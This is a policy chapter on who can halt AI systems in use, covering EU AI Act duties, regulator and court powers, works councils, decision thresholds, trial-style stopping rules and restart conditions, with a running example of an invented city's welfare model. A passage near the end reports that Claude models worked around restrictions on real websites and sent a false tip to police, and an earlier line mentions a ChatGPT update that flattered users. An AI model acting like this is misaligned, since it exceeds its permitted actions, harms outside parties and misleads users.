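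The two recipients on the invented city's review body are the most exposed to retaliation, because the welfare department pays their rent. They should be able to choose whether to sign a minority report. If the record says "a recipient" dissented, the department has only two people to suspect, so the record should say "two members" instead, and the chair should keep the names. The city should also send any decision about a member's own benefit to an official outside the department while she serves and for a year afterwards.

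## Who can halt a system in use

While the dissenters in the invented city wait a year for their evidence, the model will keep using an entry that they consider worthless. Stopping it sooner requires halt power, the authority to suspend, restrict or withdraw a system in use. Several parties usually hold some of this power, and those further from the system can't act as quickly but can stop more of it.

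| Holder | Basis | Trigger | Speed | Scope | Who can restart |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staff who operate it | Job instructions; AI Act, Article 14, from December 2027 | An output that looks wrong | Minutes | One case or one office | Usually a manager |
| Deployer | Control of its own work; AI Act, Article 26 | Any reason; a duty to act if there is a risk | Hours to weeks | All its sites | The deployer |
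| Provider | Contract and control of the servers; AI Act, Article 20 | A fault or a breach of the law | Minutes to days | All customers without their own copy | The provider |
| Board or safety committee | Company documents, agreements with authorities | A safety concern | Days | The company's products, sometimes only new ones | The same body |
| Works council | French and German labour law | No consultation, or monitoring of staff | Weeks, through a court | One employer | The employer, after consultation or agreement |
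| Regulator | GDPR, Article 58; AI Act, Article 79 | A breach or a risk | Days to months | One country, sometimes the whole EU | The regulator or a court |
| Court | Existing law | A lawsuit | Weeks to years | The parties, or everyone under a law | The court, or a new law |
| Legislature | A new law | A political majority | Months to years | The whole jurisdiction | The legislature |

The AI Act distinguishes several kinds of halt. A stop interrupts a running system, and a deployer that suspends a system temporarily stops using it. Withdrawal prevents a system from reaching new customers, while recall removes it from existing customers or disables it. If a regulator orders only a withdrawal, organisations that already have the system may be able to keep using it.

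### Inside the organisation

A caseworker in the invented city may be able to ignore a score. This helps one person, but her colleagues still receive the rest of the list. Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces the rules as legislators amended them in July. Under Article 14, providers must design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can reverse an output or interrupt the system with a stop button or something similar. Deployers must give these people the necessary authority and support. Neither rule specifies what happens to a caseworker who stops the system in a busy week and turns out to be wrong.

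A deployer can normally stop using a system whenever it likes. Article 26 of the EU AI Act will require it to suspend the system and inform the provider and the regulator if it has reason to think that the system may endanger health, safety or fundamental rights, even when staff follow the instructions. This threshold is low because a possible risk is enough, but the deployer itself decides whether the threshold is met, and the article sets no conditions for resuming use.

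Article 20 places a similar duty on the provider, which must immediately correct, withdraw, disable or recall its system if it has reason to believe that the system breaks the Act. A provider that runs the system on its own servers can do this for every customer at once. OpenAI, for instance, released an update that made ChatGPT flatter users and began withdrawing it within days.

These duties are among the postponed rules on high-risk systems, which start in December 2027 for areas such as welfare and hiring. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) sets a later date, 2 August 2028, for AI in regulated products. Until then, whether an organisation halts a system depends mostly on its contracts and on whether its managers are willing to stop it.

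Under the White House memorandum M-25-21, American federal agencies must stop using any high-impact AI system that does not meet its minimum practices, which include testing before use and continued monitoring. Agencies had until April 2026 to comply. An agency's chief AI officer can grant a waiver if compliance would increase the overall risk or seriously obstruct the agency's critical work. The memorandum gives nobody outside the agency the power to order a stop, so anyone the system has harmed has to persuade the agency to stop using it.

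#### Boards and safety committees

OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee can explicitly require safety measures, up to halting a release, even if the company's own risk thresholds would allow the release. This power is set out in terms that the company settled with the attorneys general of Delaware and California in October 2025. The committee belongs to the non-profit foundation that controls the business, and its chair may not sit on the business's board. OpenAI's well-being council, by contrast, could only advise. But the terms refer to releases, and it is less clear whether the committee could withdraw a model that millions of people already use.

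Anthropic's arrangement is more indirect. Under the design it published in 2023, its Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company, can elect a majority of the board. The trustees cannot switch off a model themselves. They could elect directors who would, but that is a slow way to deal with an urgent fault.

### Works councils

Employees in France and Germany can sometimes halt a system through their elected works council. A French employer must consult the council before it introduces new technology. In February 2025 a court in Nanterre ordered a company to suspend several AI tools until it had finished this consultation. The company argued that it was only running a pilot, but the court held that the pilot already put the tools into use. After the consultation, the company could still go ahead even if the council's opinion was negative.

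German works councils have a stronger right over a narrower range of systems. An employer needs the council's agreement to introduce technology that can monitor employees' behaviour or performance. If the two sides cannot agree, a conciliation board decides. In January 2024 the labour court in Hamburg refused to stop a company from letting staff use ChatGPT through their own accounts in a browser. The court did not regard this as monitoring by the employer, because the employer had no access to the information that ChatGPT's provider collected about staff.

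Both rights protect workers, and they benefit the people a system scores only incidentally. If the invented city's software recorded how fast each caseworker closed a file, staff representatives in such a country might be able to delay it, but not on the ground that it treated recipients unfairly.

### Regulators

Data protection law gives the affected person a limited power to stop an organisation using her data. Under Article 18 of the GDPR, someone who disputes the accuracy of her data can require the organisation to restrict its use of that data while it checks. There are exceptions, and national law can narrow the right. If the right applied in the invented city, the recipient could keep the outdated address out of her score until the city had checked it, and the city would have to tell her before using it again.

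Data protection authorities can ban the processing of personal data, temporarily or permanently. Italy's authority imposed such a ban on ChatGPT on 30 March 2023, citing among other things the lack of a legal basis for using people's data in training and the absence of age checks. OpenAI blocked Italian users the next day. The authority then published its conditions for lifting the ban, and the service came back on 28 April, after OpenAI had added a privacy notice, a form for objecting to the use of data in training and an age check.

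In 2023, the US Federal Trade Commission banned the pharmacy chain Rite Aid from using facial recognition for five years, after the company had used it without reasonable safeguards. The order also required Rite Aid to delete the images it had collected and the models built from them. Otherwise, the company could have kept the system ready to use when the ban expired.

#### What the AI Act adds

Under the AI Act, a national regulator must evaluate a system if it has sufficient reason to think that the system endangers health, safety or fundamental rights. If it finds a breach, it orders the company to correct, withdraw or recall the system, allowing at most 15 working days. If the company does not comply, the regulator can ban the system from the national market. Regulators in other member states and the European Commission then have three months to object. If any of them does, the Commission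 has six months from being notified of the ban to decide whether the ban was justified. If it was, every member state must take appropriate restrictive measures. For practices that the Act prohibits outright, the three-month and six-month limits are reduced to 30 and 60 days.

The 15 days begin only when the regulator has finished its evaluation, and the Act sets no deadline for that. A regulator can act more easily on missing paperwork. If a high-risk system has no technical documentation, or the provider has not registered it in the EU database, and the provider does not fix this, the regulator can restrict or recall the system without showing that it has harmed anyone. A challenger who lacks evidence of a pattern may want to check the database first.

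A regulator can also demand changes to a high-risk system that complies with every rule but is still dangerous, and can suspend tests on the public. The Commission may request that the provider of a general-purpose model restrict, withdraw or recall it. This power has the widest scope, because a recall would affect every service that other companies have built on the model, including those that work well.

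Regulators can make only limited use of these powers today. The chapter that grants them has applied since August 2026 under *Article 113, EU AI Act*, which the amendments left unchanged on this point. But to order a withdrawal under the ordinary procedure, a regulator must find a breach of a rule that already applies. It can act against a prohibited system now, but it can't yet act against a welfare model for lacking human oversight, because the duty to provide that oversight has not started.

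If the EU's AI Office supervises a system, a national regulator has to ask the Office to act, and the Office has up to four months to say whether it will. After ordering a company to correct something, the Office can impose penalties of up to 5% of the company's average daily turnover for each day of delay.

### Grok, and the slower route through legislation

In January 2026 users of the social network X were using Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, to make sexualised images of real women and children. Indonesia blocked Grok on 10 January, Malaysia a day later, and the Philippines within the week. All three restored access by the beginning of February, after the company assured them of new safeguards.

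The blocks were fast, and they probably added to the pressure on the company, which restricted the image tool in the same weeks. But users could get around them with a virtual private network, which hides a person's location, and people in the blocked countries lost Grok's harmless functions along with the harmful one. The governments had no control over the model, so they relied largely on what the company told them when they lifted the blocks.

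EU legislators produced a more precise rule, which took effect on 2 December 2026, almost eleven months after the first block on Grok. The AI Act now prohibits AI systems that generate realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. A provider breaks the rule if it intends its system for this purpose, or if such images are a foreseeable and reproducible result and it has not taken reasonable measures to prevent them. Providers can still offer ordinary image generators with adequate safeguards.

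Johnson, Andalibi and colleagues (2024), in *The Fall of an Algorithm*, found that passing legislation to ban a specific kind of system took far less time than getting a court to apply existing law to it. A legislature can also act before any harm occurs, as Somerville, Massachusetts, did when it banned city employees from using facial recognition.

Courts move slowly partly because someone has to build the case first. The lawyers in the Idaho dispute spent more than 2,000 hours and $40,000 on expert advice to reach a settlement. Judges may also give the losing side time to adapt. In February 2023 Germany's Federal Constitutional Court ruled that the law behind HessenDATA, police software for analysing large amounts of personal data, was unconstitutional. But it let the state of Hesse keep using the law, with restrictions, until the end of September.

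### How sure must someone be?

Anyone with halt power has to decide how much evidence is enough. Let p be the probability that the system is faulty. Pausing a sound system costs C, for instance in extra work and undetected errors. Leaving a faulty one running costs H. The expected cost of pausing is then (1 − p)C, and the expected cost of continuing is pH. Pausing is cheaper when pH is greater than (1 − p)C, which means when

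p > C/(C + H).

Suppose that in the invented city the harm from a needless pause (C) is 100 and the harm from a missed fault (H) is 400, in whatever unit the parties accept. The threshold for pausing is C/(C + H), which is 100/500, or 20%. The city should pause the model even though it is probably sound, because a missed fault would do four times as much harm as a needless pause.

If the welfare department bears all of C but only a tenth of H, because the recipients bear the rest, its own threshold for pausing is 100/(100 + 40), or 71%. Now suppose that one in ten models like this one is faulty, and that complaints suddenly rise for 60% of faulty models and 10% of sound ones. Among 100 such models, complaints would rise for six faulty ones and nine sound ones, so a rise means a 40% chance of a fault. Counting everyone's costs, the expected cost after a rise is 160 if the model keeps running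 and 60 if it is paused. For the department alone, the figures are 16 and 60, so even an honest official who considers only the department's budget will leave the model running.

This is the main reason to involve affected people in setting the threshold. They know things about H that do not appear in the accounts, such as what it costs to borrow money for rent when a benefit stops. But they should not set it alone either, because a recipient who bore nine tenths of H and only a tenth of C would want a pause at 10/(10 + 360), or about 3%. The review body, which has members from several groups, could agree on values for C and H and publish them before any dispute begins, when nobody knows which side the resulting threshold will help.

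The formula simplifies the decision. It assumes that a pause does no harm if the system is faulty. If staff have to do the extra work either way, the condition becomes p > C/H, which raises the threshold from 20% to 25%. The formula also treats a system as either sound or faulty, although most are somewhat faulty. And people will disagree about H, since there is no common measure for comparing a wrongly stopped benefit with an undetected overpayment. Even so, an official who refuses to pause when the estimated probability of a fault is 40% has to say which number is wrong.

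### Needless halts

A threshold of 20% will produce many pauses that turn out to be unnecessary. If the probability of a fault were exactly 20% each time, four in five pauses would be unnecessary. Critics of precaution are right that these pauses do harm, and that they may harm the people they are meant to protect. For example, when Amsterdam stopped Smart Check, it went back to caseworkers who had their own biases.

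But in this example four needless pauses do as much harm as one missed fault, 400 in total, so the number of needless pauses alone doesn't show that the threshold is too low. It would be better to reduce the harm each pause does. If the invented city kept a substitute ready and C fell from 100 to 25, the threshold would drop to about 6%, and a mistaken pause would hardly matter.

It also helps to stop only part of a system. The two dissenters object to only one entry, so the vendor could run the model without it while the city collects the larger sample. Even if this made the model worse, it would surely do less harm than having no model for a year. The dissenters have at least a reasonable case for this restriction, though their evidence could not justify switching off the whole model.

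A minority should therefore have a limited power to halt a system. In the invented city, any two members of the review body could order a pause of ten working days if they explained in writing why they think the probability of a fault exceeds the agreed threshold. Only a majority could extend the pause, and nobody could order a second one on the same evidence, so a determined critic could not keep the system halted for long.

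### Rules fixed in advance

Medicine has dealt with this problem for decades. In many large clinical trials, a data monitoring committee of experts independent of the sponsor and the investigators reviews the results while the trial is running. The committee can see which patients received the treatment and how they are doing, while the sponsor and the doctors usually cannot. If the results cross a boundary fixed before the trial began, the committee normally recommends stopping, and the sponsor decides whether to do so.

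The boundary for stopping a trial has to allow for repeated looks at the data. If a committee tests for a difference five times and uses the ordinary 5% threshold each time, it has about a 14% chance of a false alarm when the treatment does nothing. A common solution, the O'Brien–Fleming boundary, keeps the overall chance at 5%. With five looks, it requires a p-value below about 0.000005 at the first, and the threshold rises to about 0.04 by the last. Committees often accept weaker evidence to stop a trial for harm than to stop it because the treatment works.

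The Women's Health Initiative, an American trial of hormone therapy in more than 16,000 women, stopped in 2002 after an average of 5.2 years instead of the planned 8.5. The number of breast cancers had crossed the limit for stopping the trial, and a combined index showed that the overall harm outweighed the benefit. The researchers had set that limit years before, so nobody had to argue about it when the results came in.

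The invented city could use a simple version. Each quarter, an official from outside the welfare department would repeat 100 of the roughly 500 re-examinations, chosen at random. If the review body has decided to tolerate wrong decisions in 5% of cases, the rule could be to pause the system as soon as the official finds 11 wrong decisions among the 100. If the true error rate is 5%, the system will be paused by chance in about 1% of quarters, or 4.5% of years. If the true rate is 15%, the first check will trigger a pause about nine times in ten.

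The comparison with medical trials has limits. Patients in a trial have agreed to take part and the trial has a planned end, whereas a welfare model may be used for years on people who never consented. Trials also have a control group, which most deployers lack. Stopping rules cover only the harms someone thought to measure. In Amsterdam, a rule that compared error rates by nationality would have missed the bias against parents.

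Independence is the part most worth copying, because a sponsor or vendor who saw the early results would be tempted to explain them away. The tester should send the count to the review body and the department at the same time, and the pause should start automatically unless a majority of the review body votes against it.

### What has stopped systems in practice

Johnson and colleagues examined 40 campaigns to make organisations abandon a harmful algorithm. In 24 cases at least one organisation had dropped the system, and in the other 16 it was still in use. These figures do not give a success rate, because the researchers chose cases with plenty of public documentation and counted a product as abandoned if a single customer had stopped using it, even if dozens had not.

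Most of the abandoned systems ended because an organisation that built or used them chose to stop. Oregon's human services department had been using a tool for predicting child maltreatment for about four years when the Associated Press reported on it in 2022. A US senator contacted the department with questions about racial bias, and two weeks after the story the department decided to stop using the tool. It could evidently have done so much sooner, but outside scrutiny had now made the tool harder to keep.

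Johnson and colleagues found that courts and regulators mattered most when owners refused to cooperate, and that these cases all took much longer, often several years. Consumer products such as chatbots were stopped sooner than systems that agencies used on people without their knowledge. Pittsburgh, for example, tested predictive policing for over a year before the public heard of it. Agencies that announced their plans before launch sometimes dropped the system before it could hurt anyone.

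Anthropic also imposed its own suspension, in October 2026, but only after harm to outsiders. The company disclosed in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) that its Claude models had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some that belonged to US government agencies. In most cases a model had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic considered the effects minimal, but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. It left customers' access unchanged.

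In one July case, a model had sent a false tip about unsolved murders to a Philadelphia police website. According to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip...* (2026), the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable". The tip had landed among the spam, so it probably did little damage. But for those two months nobody could have halted the system in response, however good the rules for halting it were, because the company had not noticed the incident and the police did not know that an AI system was responsible. An organisation that lets software act on outsiders' systems needs somebody to read the logs every day, and a duty to tell those outsiders promptly when something goes wrong.

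### Why halts fail

#### Nothing to fall back on

A formula that decides how many hours of home care people receive is harder to switch off than a standalone chatbot, because those people still need care the next morning. When US courts ruled against such formulas, officials scrambled to build a new process and train people to make the assessments. Johnson and colleagues advise organisations to plan and budget from the start for operating without the system. The AI Act mentions backup plans only as one way to make a high-risk system robust, so a provider may choose another.

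The invented city has an unusually good fallback, since it can draw all 2,000 names by lot. It already draws 500 of them this way, so the staff know how. The city would find fewer errors, but no recipient's payment would depend on how quickly the vendor repaired the model.

Officials can also persuade themselves that they can't stop a system. According to Pi and colleagues, São Paulo's authorities defended the metro's facial recognition system partly by citing the money they had already invested. That money is gone whether or not the system runs, so C should include only future costs.

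#### A contract that forbids it

A provider can sign away its power to halt a system before anyone needs it to use that power. Google's cloud contract with the Israeli government, for example, barred the company from withdrawing its services. Such a clause is understandable, because a government doesn't want a foreign company to be able to switch off its services.

A deployer can also limit its own ability to halt a system, for instance by guaranteeing the vendor a minimum number of scores each year. The invented city should insist on a right to suspend the model without a penalty, and on the vendor's help in running a restricted version. If it waits until there is a dispute, the vendor will have a strong reason to charge for both.

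#### Copies beyond reach

Once people have downloaded a model, its provider can stop distributing it but cannot take it back. A regulator can order the companies it knows about to stop, but someone with a copy on a private computer may never hear of the order. The EU's new ban on intimate images allows for this by calling for corrective measures that are reasonable given how the provider released the system, for example as open source. That is realistic, but it means the last chance to fully halt such a model may be when the provider decides whether to release it.

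#### A return under a new name

PredPol sold American police departments software that predicted where crime would occur. A month after the Los Angeles police stopped using the software, the company renamed itself Geolitica and replaced the slogan "The Predictive Policing Company" with "Data-Driven Community Policing". Other cities had contracts with the company that the public did not know about. In 2023 SoundThinking, which makes the gunshot detection system ShotSpotter, acquired some of Geolitica's intellectual property and continued to maintain versions of the prediction software.

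Some reuse is legitimate, since a company may have fixed the fault. But a halt that names only a product is easy to evade. An order should describe what the system does, such as ranking neighbourhoods by predicted crime, and should cover successors that do the same thing. Making vendors liable would also help. In Arkansas the state paid $460,000 to three people whose home care it had cut, while the organisation that developed the formula paid nothing towards the settlement and could keep supplying it elsewhere.

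#### Old decisions that stand

Switching off a system does not undo its past decisions. In most cases where an organisation dropped a system after using it, Johnson and colleagues found no sign that the organisation had reopened those decisions. Employers did not screen rejected applicants again, for example. Britain's exam boards, however, replaced every grade that the algorithm had assigned in 2020. In Arkansas, the three people received compensation, but hundreds of others with similar cuts did not.

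A halt order should therefore list the people affected and set a deadline for reviewing their cases. The invented city would have to keep the old model and its records under seal, so that the tester could still work out whom the fault had put on the list.

### Switching it back on

The deployer of a faulty system is usually also the party that restarts it. This is tolerable after a short technical stop, but not after a dispute about harm, because the deployer would be judging its own repair. Veterans Affairs judged its own repair of its claims tool.

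Italy's handling of ChatGPT is a better example, because the authority wrote down its conditions for restoring the service while it was off. An outsider should be able to check whether such conditions are met. If the invented city paused its model because it picked too many women, the vendor would have to submit the repaired version, and the tester would run it on new pairs of files that the vendor had not seen. The review body would then vote, and the city would have to publish the result before the next list went out.

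A restarted system should be checked more closely in its first weeks than it was in the months before the halt. The city could begin by letting the system select 200 people instead of 1,500, draw the other names by lot, and have the outside official repeat all 200 re-examinations. If the repair has failed, far fewer people will have received a letter because of the fault.
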